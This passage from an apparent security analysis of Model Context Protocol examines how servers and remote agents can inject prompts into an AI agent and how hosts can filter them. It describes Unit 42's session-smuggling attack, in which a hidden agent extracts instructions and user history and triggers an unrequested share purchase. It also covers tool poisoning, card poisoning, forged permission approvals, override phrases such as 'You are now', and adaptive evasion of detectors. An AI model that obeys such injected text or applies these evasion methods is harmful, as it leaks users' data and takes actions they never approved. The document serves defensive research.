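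An event reaches the model as text inside a tag that names the channel, so the model can at least distinguish it from what the user types. The server also provides instructions that Claude Code adds to the system prompt, but it receives nothing back unless it gives the model a reply tool. In the main example in Anthropic's *Channels reference*, a monitoring system reports a failed build, and Claude responds by reading files or running commands. Outside text can therefore start work in a session with access to the user's files while the user is away.

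Anthropic restricts channels in several ways. The user must name the server with the `--channels` option when starting the session; an ordinary MCP configuration isn't enough. During the preview, the server must also be on Anthropic's list of approved plugins or the organisation's own list. On Team and Enterprise plans, channels are off until an owner enables them.

The last check is on the sender. An approved channel keeps a list of people who may send messages and silently drops messages from anyone else. To join the list for Telegram or Discord, a user messages the bot, receives a code and approves that code in the Claude Code session. The list has to identify people rather than chat rooms, because approving a room would let everyone in it put text in front of the model.

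This check runs inside the channel's server, before the server forwards the event. It blocks strangers' messages when the server works as intended, but a malicious server can skip it, and the user then depends on the `--channels` option and the list of approved plugins. The check also ignores the message's content, so if a trusted colleague pastes in text from a web page that contains a prompt injection, the message will get through.

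Permission relay makes the choice of server more important still. A channel can request Claude Code's permission prompts so that the user can approve commands from a phone. Claude Code accepts an answer only if it includes the identifier of an open prompt, but the server receives that identifier from Claude Code. A hostile server with this feature could therefore approve a shell command without the user's consent, though Anthropic reviews the security of channel plugins before approving them.

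Turning channels off stops the events but leaves the rest of the server working, including its tools. Most coding sessions would be unaffected, but a team that uses Claude Code to respond to alerts overnight could no longer do so.

### Messages from a remote agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for handing tasks from one agent to another. The remote agent may belong to a different organisation and run its own model, so it can write new prompts during the exchange.

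Unit 42 showed how a malicious remote agent can exploit this, in an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The researchers built a financial assistant that worked for the user and a malicious research assistant that the financial assistant consulted. The research assistant accepts a task, sends extra messages while the task is open, and then returns the expected answer.

In one demonstration, the user asked for their investment portfolio and then for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other demonstration, the hidden messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. The user received the expected news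 summary both times. The intermediate messages appeared in the developer's interface, but Unit 42 notes that an ordinary chat product would probably hide them.

Unit 42 gives no success rate for these two demonstrations and had not seen the attack in real use. It also stresses that the weakness lies in the trust between the agents, not in A2A itself. Its comparison with MCP is less convincing, because an MCP server that uses sampling can mount an attack that adapts over several turns. Unit 42 describes MCP servers as generally stateless and static, and so unable to do this.

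The user's agent can't block all of a remote agent's messages, because one of them is the answer. It could accept only a single final reply and pass any earlier question from the remote agent to the user. This restriction would have stopped both demonstrations as Unit 42 ran them, though an attacker could move the injected instruction into the final reply. The restriction would also slow down legitimate agents, such as a travel agent that needs the dates of a trip.

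It also would not cover text that arrives before the task begins. An A2A agent publishes a description of itself, called an agent card, which other agents read when deciding where to send work. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious agent hides instructions in its card. A cryptographic signature can prove who wrote the card, but the card can still contain an attack.

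Unit 42 recommends that sensitive actions, such as buying shares, require a confirmation that the model can't influence. This seems the most useful restriction here, because it works wherever the attacker hides the instruction.

### How VS Code treats each type

VS Code accepts most of these request types, but their use depends heavily on the user being present. VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* gives the current rules for the Copilot harness, the software that runs Copilot's agent sessions.

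VS Code allows sampling only during an active turn, while the agent is handling a user's request, and only for approved servers. In Autopilot, a mode in which the agent continues without stopping for the user, the server must already have approval. VS Code declines elicitation requests made outside an active turn and cancels those made in Autopilot.

Under the MCP specification, a decline is an explicit no, while a cancellation means the user dismissed the question, and the server may ask again later. A server could therefore keep asking in Autopilot, where nobody will answer.

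In Autopilot, VS Code blocks the type of request with the lower risk of prompt injection and allows the riskier one. It cancels elicitation requests, which are meant for a person, because nobody is present to fill in a form. Sampling requests, which send a server's free text to the model, continue unattended. Approval covers the server and not each prompt, so an attacker who compromises an approved server can exploit that approval. A more cautious host would also suspend sampling whenever the user is away.

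The rules for apps are better. When an app sends a message, VS Code places it in the chat input box and leaves the user to send it. Context updates appear as attachments. The user can read, edit or delete the text before the model sees it, and an honest app loses only the ability to continue without a click. The drawback is that once the user presses send, the model has no obvious reason to treat the app's words differently from the user's own. A hurried user could miss a hidden instruction in a long draft and send it with their own authority.

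VS Code still supports roots for older servers, but warns developers that the folders a server receives may differ from those open in the editor.

### Ranking the types

Four questions help to decide which types to restrict:

- Does the request carry free text to the model?
- Does it expose private context?
- Can it trigger an action?
- Does the task fail without it?

A host may refuse a type of request because of the text it carries, what it exposes or the actions it allows. If a ban would make the task fail, a milder restriction makes more sense. The table starts with the types that tasks can most easily do without and, where two are about equal, puts the riskier one higher. This order is a judgement based on how the requests work, and a host may have good reason to change it.

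Elicitation is fairly safe for the model, but it comes low in the table because so many sign-ins and payments depend on it. Messages from remote agents come last because they carry every risk and the task can't succeed without them.

| Rank | Type | Free text to the model? | Private context exposed? | Can it trigger an action? | Does the task fail without it? | Suitable restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
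| 1 | Sampling with wider context | Yes | Yes, possibly from other servers | Not by itself | Rarely | Always treat `includeContext` as "none" |
| 2 | Folder lists | No | Folder paths and names | No | Rarely | Refuse, or list one folder |
| 3 | Sampling with tools | Yes | Only what the host adds | Yes, through the server's tools | Sometimes, for agent loops | Declare `sampling` without `tools` |
| 4 | Events pushed into a session | Yes | Yes, if the model can reply | Yes | Only for alerts and chat links | Keep off by default, then limit servers and senders |
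| 5 | App context updates | Yes | No | Not until the next message | Sometimes, when the model needs the user's selection | Show as an attachment |
| 6 | App messages | Yes | Not directly | Yes | Sometimes, for buttons that start a reply | Place in the input box unsent |
| 7 | Plain-text sampling | Yes | Only what the host adds | Not by itself | Often, if the server has no model | Approve each server and run without tools |
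| 8 | Elicitation | No, unless an agent answers | Whatever the user enters | Yes, such as a payment | Often, for sign-ins and missing details | Allow only when a person can answer |
| 9 | Messages from a remote agent | Yes | Whatever the user's agent reveals | Yes | Yes | Limit messages during the task and confirm sensitive actions |

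## Limits the protocol sets on when a server may ask

A client may accept a type of request but not want it at every moment. Earlier revisions of MCP left the timing largely to the server. The 2026-07-28 revision makes three changes: a server may send requests only as part of a call the client has made, it no longer has its own channel for sending them, and new servers should not use sampling. Each change began as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP).

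### A request must belong to a call

Under the 2025-11-25 revision, a server on the internet could send requests to the client on two streams. One stream carried the server's answer to a call, and the specification recommended that any request on it relate to that call. The other stream was optional and carried everything else, so a server could use it to ask for a completion while the user was doing nothing.

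Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026), or SEP-2260, forbids this. Every sampling, elicitation or roots request must now belong to a call from the client, for instance to run a tool. The proposal includes an example of what a server may no longer do, which in outline is:

```python
async def background_task():
    while True:
        await asyncio.sleep(60)
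        await session.create_message(...)
```

This loop sends a sampling request every minute, so it would send the user's model 1,440 prompts over a connection that stays open all day. A client that receives a request with no matching call should return error -32602, which means "invalid params".

The main reason for the rule is that software carrying MCP messages is simpler if it doesn't have to keep a connection open in case the server sends a request. The project also argues that users will understand why a question has appeared, and that a client can judge a request better when the request is linked to the call that needs the answer. The rule was easy to adopt, since a scan of GitHub found only one repository that broke it, which belonged to the proposal's author. The project rejected a separate capability for standalone sampling because nobody seemed to want one.

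The rule gives some protection against prompt injection. A hostile server can no longer start sending prompts after the user has left. The client can also compare each prompt with the call it belongs to, so a request for a 1,000-word story during a weather lookup looks suspicious.

But the rule would not have blocked any of Unit 42's three demonstrations, because the server sent its hidden instructions while summarising code at the user's request. The rule also doesn't limit how many requests a server can make during a call, and a hostile server can get more calls by urging the model, in its tool description, to use the tool often.

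Enforcement is harder on connections that use older revisions, where a sampling request doesn't have to identify the call it belongs to. Over HTTP, the client can check which stream the request arrived on. A local server sends everything through one pipe, so the client can check only whether some call is still open. A hostile server could get past that check by keeping a single call open for a long time.

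### The server loses its channel

SEP-2322, a Model Context Protocol proposal, goes further by removing the server's means of sending a request. Its stated reason is the cost of running servers, not prompt injection. A large service runs many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which sends each incoming message to any free copy. If copy A asks the user a question in the middle of a tool call, the answer may go to copy B, which has no record of the call, while copy A waits for a reply that might take days. Shared storage or special routing can fix this, but both are expensive and can fail.

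Under the 2026-07-28 revision, the server ends the call and lists what it needs, and the client calls again with the answers. The proposal illustrates this with a tool that updates bug reports in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's project-tracking service:

1. The client calls `update_work_item` to mark bug 4522 as resolved.
2. The project's rules require a reason. The server returns an `InputRequiredResult` with an elicitation request that offers four choices, including "Fixed" and "Duplicate". The first call is now over.
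3. The user picks "Duplicate". The client sends the original call again with a new identifier and the user's answer.
4. A duplicate needs a link to the original bug, so the server returns a second `InputRequiredResult`.
5. The user enters 4301, and the client makes the call a third time.
6. The server updates the bug and returns an ordinary result, with its `resultType` set to "complete".

The server's reply in step 4 looks like this, with the question itself left out:

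```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "duplicate_of": { "method": "elicitation/create", "params": {} }
    },
    "requestState": "eyJyZXNvbHV0aW9uIjoiRHVwbGljYXRlIn0..."
  }
}
```

The server doesn't have to store anything between calls, because `requestState` holds the user's first answer. The server sends a sampling request in the same way, as another entry in `inputRequests`.

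A server may respond like this to only three kinds of call, according to Model Context Protocol:

- `tools/call`, which runs a tool
- `resources/read`, which reads data the server offers
- `prompts/get`, which fetches a prompt template

A server can no longer ask for anything when the host lists its tools. Some servers used to send the user to a web page as soon as the connection opened, and they now have to wait for a call that requires the user to visit the page.

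A server can answer the last two calls on the list with a prompt for the user's model, which is easy to overlook because reading a resource seems passive. A cautious host can omit sampling from the capability list it attaches to these calls.

The original proposal also listed a fourth call, for tasks that run in the background. According to Model Context Protocol, the final revision moved tasks into an optional extension, in which the client uses the `tasks/update` method to send any input the server needs. A host that supports the extension needs to apply the same checks there.

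### Refusing by not calling again

A client can refuse a request under the new pattern by not retrying the call, but the host still has to tell its model that the tool didn't finish. The model may then call the tool again, which lets the server make the request again. The client should therefore record the refusal and block the tool, or at least the request, for the rest of the task.

The client can also count the rounds, because each one requires a new call. Körbächer (2026) points out in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that the protocol allows a server to ask for more input forever, and advises server developers to stop after a sensible number of rounds. A hostile server will ignore that advice, so the client needs its own cap. The cap should count individual requests as well as rounds, because one result can contain several requests.

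A server can still write the same things in a request. In the Model Context Protocol Python SDK, the old method for sending a sampling request fails on a 2026-07-28 connection because the server has no channel to the client. But if the server puts the same request in an `InputRequiredResult`, the request reaches the same client function as before. With some changes to its code, Unit 42's hostile server could still deliver its prompts word for word.

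The old channel also remains available on connections that use the 2025-11-25 revision or earlier. A hostile server could claim to support only an old revision, and a client that agreed to use it would lose the new limits. A host can prevent this by refusing old revisions, but then it can't connect to legitimate servers that haven't been updated.

The project may also give servers a new way to contact the client first. Model Context Protocol (2026), a roadmap last updated on 16 November, prioritises "server-initiated events", which would let a server tell the client that a long job has finished. If a host runs its model whenever an event arrives, as Claude Code does with channels, the server can again choose when its text reaches the model, even though the event itself isn't a request to the model.

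### The state string

The server creates the `requestState` string for its own later use. The client must return it unchanged, without reading it or making any assumptions about its contents. Because a malicious client can break these rules, the server must treat the returned string as if an attacker had written it.

In Körbächer's example, a server needs the user's confirmation before deleting files `a`, `b` and `c`. It sends the client a string that records that the job is at step 1 and names the three files. A dishonest client changes the step to 2 and replaces the three names with `/etc/passwd`, a system file. If the server trusts the altered string, it deletes that file without asking the user.

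Encoding the string doesn't prevent this. In the Azure DevOps example, the visible part is ordinary base64, which anyone can decode to `{"resolution":"Duplicate"}` and change. When the string affects permissions, access to data or the server's decisions, the 2026-07-28 revision requires the server to protect it cryptographically and reject any version that fails the check. The server should also tie the string to one user and one call, and give it a short expiry time. A dishonest client could still send a valid string twice before it expires, so a server that issues a one-time refund, for example, has to keep a record of the strings it has accepted.

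These rules protect an honest server from a dishonest client, so they do little against prompt injection. However, the string may create a gap in a host's content filter, because the filter isn't allowed to look inside it. This is harmless as long as the string only goes back to the server, but Körbächer warns that some clients may copy it into the conversation or into records of tool calls. If the model can read those, a hostile server could hide an instruction in the string and bypass the filter. The host should keep the string out of the model's context, which it can do without reading the string.

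### Why the project deprecated sampling

Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gives three reasons for deprecating sampling. Few clients support it, although it has existed since the protocol's first revision in November 2024. It is complicated to build, because a client must implement human approval, model selection, security measures and support for repeated tool use. Servers can also call a model provider themselves instead.

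The first two reasons are connected. Much of the work of supporting sampling is making it safe, and this seems to have put developers off, as the Model Context Protocol proposal for sampling with tools had already suggested. Adding tools then made sampling even harder to support.

The twelve-month minimum before removal comes from a new policy, the project's first of this kind. The project once removed message batching just one release after adding it, according to Model Context Protocol. The roadmap lists the next two releases for March and September 2027. Only the September release falls after the minimum period, so it is the first that could drop sampling, though the maintainers may keep the feature longer.

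Individual software kits can change their behaviour on their own schedules. mcpkit's *SEP-2577 Deprecations* promises unchanged behaviour only until version 0.4 of that third-party kit. Clients and servers that agree to use an older revision of the protocol will still have sampling after the protocol drops it. A host that wants to stop sampling therefore has to refuse it explicitly rather than wait for the protocol to remove it.

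The official Model Context Protocol kits also contain conflicting advice for server developers. The advice in the TypeScript kit is to call a provider with their own API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer. The advice in the Python kit is to replace the old sampling method with an `InputRequiredResult`. A developer who follows the Python advice and puts the same prompt in the `InputRequiredResult` will still be using sampling.

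### Does removing sampling make users safer?

Van Gent argues that deprecating sampling has a "net positive" effect on security. Sampling exposes users to prompt injection and data theft, so removing it reduces both risks. He adds that the change creates no new security concerns.

The first part of this argument is right about hostile servers, which lose the free computing, separate prompts and completions that sampling gave them.

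The claim that there are no new concerns is harder to accept. When a server calls a provider itself, the client can't read the prompt, filter it, cap the number of calls or log them. The user's data may also go to a company the user has never heard of. Kevin Rohan Vaz, a software engineer at SmartBear, argues in slides for a talk on sampling that with direct calls, users can't see, edit or reject what the server sends to the model, and every server needs its own keys and billing.

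Vaz overstates how much control users had before. He describes sampling as leaving the user "always in control", but the specification only recommends approval, and VS Code approves a server once rather than each prompt. A hostile server also never had to use sampling for its own purposes, because it could always have sent the user's data to a provider without telling anyone.

The loss of oversight therefore mainly concerns honest servers, but it still matters because an honest server can pass on a poisoned document. With sampling, a careful host could filter the document before a model read it. When servers call a model directly, the user depends on each server's developer to filter it, and the developer of a small tool may not bother.

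A second objection comes from discord-mcp, a server for Discord. Its summarising tools need no key from a model provider and keep working when the user switches to a client with a different model. When the client doesn't support sampling, the server returns its raw prompt as the tool result, and the host's model writes the summary.

Van Gent's case partly addresses both objections. A server that calls a provider directly has full control over the model and its settings. Servers also can't depend on sampling, because so few clients support it. The discord-mcp fallback gives some support to the second point, since the server needs another method for clients without sampling. But neither point addresses Vaz's complaint, which is about the user's control rather than the server's.

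Van Gent also considers making sampling an optional extension, so that those who want it could keep it. He rejects this because existing kits would need new logic to switch the feature off by default across several revisions of the protocol, and mistakes would be likely. This is a reasonable concern for the kits' maintainers, but it has little to do with prompt injection, because a client can already refuse sampling by not declaring it.

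For a host, the choice between sampling and its two replacements looks like this:

| | Sampling | The server calls a provider | The server returns its prompt as a tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the model? | The user | The server's developer | The user |
| Can the host read the prompt first? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the host cap the model calls? | Yes | Only by limiting tool calls | Yes, as part of the main conversation |
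| Does the server receive the completion? | Yes | Yes | Not automatically |
| Where does a poisoned document go? | Into a separate prompt, if the host isolates it | To the server's own model | Into the main conversation |

The last column is the most worrying for prompt injection, because strangers can write Discord messages and the fallback puts their text straight into the main conversation. A server that calls a provider itself is safer in this respect, because only the provider's answer reaches that conversation.

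Removing sampling probably makes users a little safer, mainly because hostile servers lose a convenient tool. The benefit is small because few clients ever offered sampling, and it could disappear if many honest servers choose the fallback that discord-mcp uses.

### The route through tool results

A hostile server that can no longer use sampling can still write tool descriptions and tool results, and both reach the model. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, published in November 2026, Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli measured how well such attacks work on recent models. None of their 25 attack classes depends on sampling.

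They gave each agent an honest server with five tools, including one that sends data over the web, and a malicious server with poisoned tools. They also planted a secret in the agent's working folder. Then they gave the agent a harmless task and watched whether it tried to read the secret or send something to an address they controlled. They repeated this for 45 attack scenarios on 18 models and 12 agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools).

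The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the trials that produced a verdict. The model made by far the most difference:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the twelve frameworks, and none of the twelve deliberately checked tool descriptions for attacks. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, largely by accident. It does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked scenarios where the malicious server copied the name of a legitimate tool.

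The trials counted as successes had different outcomes. The secret demonstrably reached the attackers' address in 255 trials, or about 2.8% of those with a verdict. In most of the other successes, the model made the call the attacker wanted, but to a dummy tool that sent nothing or only read a planted file. The 2.8% figure therefore underestimates how often a real attacker would steal something, and 22.9% may overestimate it.

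The study is better evidence about tool descriptions than about tool results, because 26 of its 45 scenarios place the attack in a description and the main tables give no separate rate for results. Birhan and colleagues tested malicious tool responses in a smaller benchmark and found a similarly wide gap between models. Both studies show that a server can still attack many current models without sampling.

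Shaikh and Montaruli also reported their findings to four organisations, all of which declined to treat the problem as theirs to fix. One report concerned a server that changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Those responsible for the MCP software kit replied that protection comes from the host reviewing tool calls. The same kind of work made sampling too complicated for most clients, and hosts must still do it even if sampling is removed.

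## Filtering the content of requests and replies

A host that still accepts sampling can inspect and change each request before it runs the model, and inspect the reply before the server receives it. The 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol recommends that both sides validate message content, but leaves the method to developers. One workable order is:

1. Check the structure of the message.
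2. Rewrite its fields: replace the system prompt, set `includeContext` to "none", refuse tools and lower `maxTokens`.
3. Place the server's text in a fixed template that marks it as untrusted.
4. Scan the text with patterns and a classifier, a model trained to sort text into harmless and hostile.
5. Run the model without the user's conversation or the host's tools.
6. Scan the reply.
7. Return the reply to the server.

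Checking the structure, rewriting the fields and isolating the run all follow fixed rules, so they work the same way whatever the wording. The scans work only if they detect the attack, and the template helps only if the model follows it.

### Checking the structure and rewriting the fields

In the 2026-07-28 revision, a message that contains tool results may contain nothing else, and every tool call in the history needs a matching result immediately after it. The client can reject a request that breaks these rules. A host that expects only text can also reject images and audio, which a text scanner can't read.

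A well-formed attack passes this check. The host could catch invented replies in the history by rejecting any "assistant" message that doesn't match a completion it returned during the call. But this rule would also block the sample replies that some legitimate servers write as examples for the model.

The client may replace the system prompt in the server's request with its own, which stops the server from issuing standing instructions. It may also drop `metadata`, which would otherwise go to the model provider and could have effects the host doesn't know about. The host can also set a lower token limit than the server's `maxTokens`.

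Tools need different treatment, because a client that hasn't declared support for them has to return an error, not quietly delete the field.

Rewriting fields doesn't remove hostile text from the prompt. If the host discards the system prompt, the server can put the same words in its first "user" message, where they carry less authority but still reach the model. A low token limit also cuts off some answers to legitimate requests.

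### Marking the server's text as untrusted

The template corrects the false impression that the user wrote the request. It might identify the text between two markers as written by a server named `code-tools` and instruct the model to treat it only as a writing task. The host should generate new markers each time so the server can't include the closing marker in its text.

Filtering is harder for sampling requests than for tool results, because an instruction is suspicious in a tool result but expected in a sampling request. A template that told the model to ignore all instructions would break every legitimate summarising tool. The model has to follow the server's request to summarise a file and ignore any instructions within the file, but the protocol has no field that separates the two.

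Unit 42 recommends strict templates that separate the user's content from the server's additions, but doesn't explain how a client would tell the two apart. The host could write the summarising instruction itself for tools it knows, and accept only the file's text from the server. This is safer, but someone has to write a template for each tool.

Marking alone is weak against a determined attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested Spotlighting, which uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from the rest. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When the researchers adapted their attacks to the defence, the success rate rose above 95%.

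### Origin tagging in AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot propose making marking part of the protocol. Their extension, AttestMCP, tags each sampling request with the server it came from, so that the client can distinguish it from a prompt the user typed.

The extension also gives each message a cryptographic code that ties its contents to the server's identity. Each server needs a signed certificate listing the capabilities it may use. A timestamp and a one-time number prevent anyone from resending an old message. Data can pass between servers only with the user's permission.

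Maloyan and Namiot added AttestMCP to their client and repeated their attacks. The success rate of sampling attacks fell from 67.2% to 11.3%, and each message took a few milliseconds longer. However, they say they did not test attackers who tried to get around AttestMCP, and the Spotlighting result shows how much such attempts can matter.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the tag, because they tested all the protections together. The example certificate in their paper covers only resources and tools, so a client that enforced it would reject every sampling request from that server, tagged or not. They don't report which certificate the attacking server held, or what the client did with the tag after reading it.

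A tag wouldn't stop a hostile server that had a valid certificate for sampling, because its prompts would arrive with the correct name attached. Maloyan and Namiot list such servers among the threats that AttestMCP doesn't address.

A host can add the tag without changing the protocol, since it can already tell from its separate clients where every request came from. Maloyan and Namiot accept this, but argue that the protocol should require the tag rather than leave it to each host.

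### Scanning for known signs of an attack

Unit 42 proposes checks on both the request and the reply. In the request, the host would look for:

- markers that some models use to separate instructions from other text
- text posing as a system message
- attempts to assign the model a role, such as "You are now"
- hidden content, such as invisible characters or text encoded in Base64

The host would then strip suspicious patterns and control characters, and set a token limit to suit the type of task.

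The host would check the reply for unexpected tool calls, references to malicious domains, and instructions about later behaviour, such as "For all future requests". It would remove phrases that resemble instructions and ask the user to approve any tool call. Unit 42 also suggests flagging servers that use an unusual number of tokens or send requests unusually often.

Unit 42 gives no measurements for any of these checks, so their detection and false alarm rates are unknown. The checks would probably catch a crude attack, but an attacker can reword a phrase to avoid a pattern. Harmless files can also match the patterns. For example, a chatbot's source code may well contain "You are now" and a block of Base64. Removing instruction-like phrases would also ruin the summary of an installation guide.

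Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) report the closest measurements in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. They tested CASCADE, their own filter for text on its way to an MCP host, on 5,000 sample texts. A set of 93 patterns, used alone, caught 61% of the malicious texts and flagged 6% of the harmless ones.

CASCADE also has an output guard that looks for words such as "password" and "token". The samples contained no replies, so the software ran the guard on the beginning of each input. The guard blocked 27 texts, of which 23 were harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. A reply scan built on such keywords could easily block harmless replies too.

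The audit also shows that surrounding words can change a scan's result, so the host should scan the server's original text without the template around it. Putting harmless texts inside a neutral description of a tool call cut the share that CASCADE flagged from 21.2% to 3.2%.

### Running the model and returning the reply

The host then runs the model on the template and the server's text alone. A hostile prompt can't extract the user's emails or call the filesystem server, because neither is available in that run. The server still influences what the model writes, so the completion may be false or too long, or may contain an instruction meant for the main conversation.

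The reply scan looks for such an instruction. The host also has to scan the final tool result, because the server can add the instruction there.

If the client refuses a request, it shouldn't tell the server which check failed. In the automated tests by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker could see the detector's score and verdict, which helped it revise its attacks.

The table illustrates how the procedure would handle two requests and does not report test results. Both requests come from a tool like Unit 42's `code_summarizer`, and both include a system prompt and a limit of 2,000 tokens. The hostile one also contains instructions to write a 1,000-word story, call `writeFile`, and include a line telling the assistant to talk like a pirate from then on.

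| Step | Honest request | Hostile request |
|---|---|---|
| Check structure | Passes | Passes, because it is well formed |
| Rewrite fields | Loses its system prompt, and its limit falls to 400 tokens | Same changes, so the full story no longer fits |
| Add template | The model sees that a server wrote the request | The model may still follow the extra instructions |
| Scan request | Passes, unless the code contains a suspicious phrase | The pirate instruction may match a pattern, but the story probably won't |
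| Run in isolation | Produces the summary | Can't read the conversation or call `writeFile` |
| Scan reply | Passes | May catch the pirate instruction |
| Return | The server receives the summary | The server receives whatever is left, and can add the pirate instruction to its tool result |

The token limit does more to stop the story than either scan. Isolation prevents the file from being written even if both scans miss the attack.

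### How well classifiers detect injections

Classifiers can recognise attacks that don't match a fixed pattern, but their accuracy varies widely. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen of them on the output of agents' tools, using two agent benchmarks (AgentDojo and the customer-service simulation τ-bench) and BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted attacks.

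The table gives results for five of the classifiers. The false alarm rates are for the default settings. For the detection rates, Liu adjusted each classifier to flag 1% of the harmless texts in the benchmark.

| Classifier | False alarms, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
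| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard performed best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but was almost useless on AgentDojo. At its default setting, it wrongly flagged a tool's message saying that the user's password had been updated. Across all fifteen detectors, the false alarm rate on tool output ranged from zero to more than 90%.

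Liu attributes the differences in detection to training. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full examples from BIPIA. It also included many of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those attacks and 55.8% of the ones that weren't in its training data, so training on the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was different.

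Liu didn't test any classifier on sampling requests. A classifier trained to flag instructions in tool output might constantly flag legitimate sampling requests, since every one contains an instruction. Developers would have to measure the false positive rate on their own servers' requests.

Liu's results also suggest that classifiers would often miss a request like Unit 42's hidden story. BIPIA includes attacks that ask the model to do a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, again after training on similar examples. The next best classifier caught 39%, and the others caught at most 20%.

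Classifiers raise more false alarms on security-related text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) describe a classifier with an F1 score above 0.98 on familiar data that flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) They tried every threshold on three classifiers they had trained, and none reached an F1 score of 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of the harmless prompts. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms, but a server that summarises security reports could have many.

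A larger model doesn't solve the problem. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on web pages, half of which contained an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the general-purpose models, at about 0.91, but flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged fewer than 5% but scored lower, at about 0.85.

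A much smaller classifier that they trained scored between 0.93 and 0.98, with false alarms on 1.4% to 7.4% of pages. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models. However, its training examples came from the same collection as the test, and Liu's results suggest that it might do much worse on sampling requests.

Chen and colleagues also found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when they asked it only to classify the text. A second call to the host's own model, separate from the task, could therefore catch some attacks that would succeed in the main run.

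### Attackers who adapt

All these detection rates come from fixed sets of attacks. A real attacker, such as a server that sees each completion, can revise an attack until it gets through.

Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors against attackers who adapted to them. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo output in Liu's tests, so some of its resistance may come from flagging so much. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

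These detectors date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers gave their attackers more computing power than many real attackers have. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. But evading detectors may take little effort. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that simple rewording made detectors miss more attacks, and describes the increase as a lower bound.

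Newer models remain vulnerable when no detector protects them. Chen and colleagues first tried existing injections, unchanged, on seven agents and succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. With revisions and up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate was 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

### How the scoring changes the result

A filter's published accuracy also depends on what counts as an alarm. CASCADE can allow a text, deny it or refer it to a person. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş scored one test run in two ways, first counting referrals as alarms and then counting only denials:

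| | Referrals and denials count | Only denials count |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts caught | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 11.70% | 1.51% |

A developer could truthfully advertise 95% detection or 1.5% false alarms, but not both. Neither column shows that CASCADE sent 68.5% of texts to a person, which would be unworkable for most hosts. When the researchers added a local language model to review some of the referrals, denials rose from 51 to 1,543, but the first column didn't change. A useful report therefore has to give the share of requests that the filter allows, denies and refers.

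The choice of test data matters as much. About two-thirds of the 5,000 texts consisted of another text inside one of five standard wrappers, and each wrapper appeared only with malicious texts or only with harmless ones. A rule based only on the wrapper caught 72.8% of the malicious texts with no false alarms, outperforming the 93 patterns. On texts without wrappers or duplicates, the full filter caught 85.8% of the malicious texts and flagged 21.1% of the harmless ones. Only five texts concerned abuse of sampling, too few to estimate how well CASCADE would handle it.

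### Why a small false alarm rate can be too high

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that harmless prompts often dominate real traffic, so even a modest false alarm rate can make a filter unusable. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that servers send a host 10,000 sampling requests and 10 of them are hostile. The host's classifier catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests:

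- Of the 10 hostile requests, it flags 9.
- Of the 9,990 harmless requests, it flags about 100.

Only about 8% of the 109 alerts correspond to real attacks. If the host blocks every request the classifier flags, it stops 9 attacks but also blocks about 100 legitimate requests. If it asks the user each time, the user will learn that the warnings are nearly always wrong.

At GPT-6 Astra's false alarm rate on web pages, the same host would get roughly 1,400 to 1,500 false alerts. For half of the alerts to be real, the classifier could flag no more than about 0.09% of harmless requests. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless outputs in Liu's main AgentDojo test but 0.7% of those in τ-bench, a rate that would give this host about 70 false alerts.

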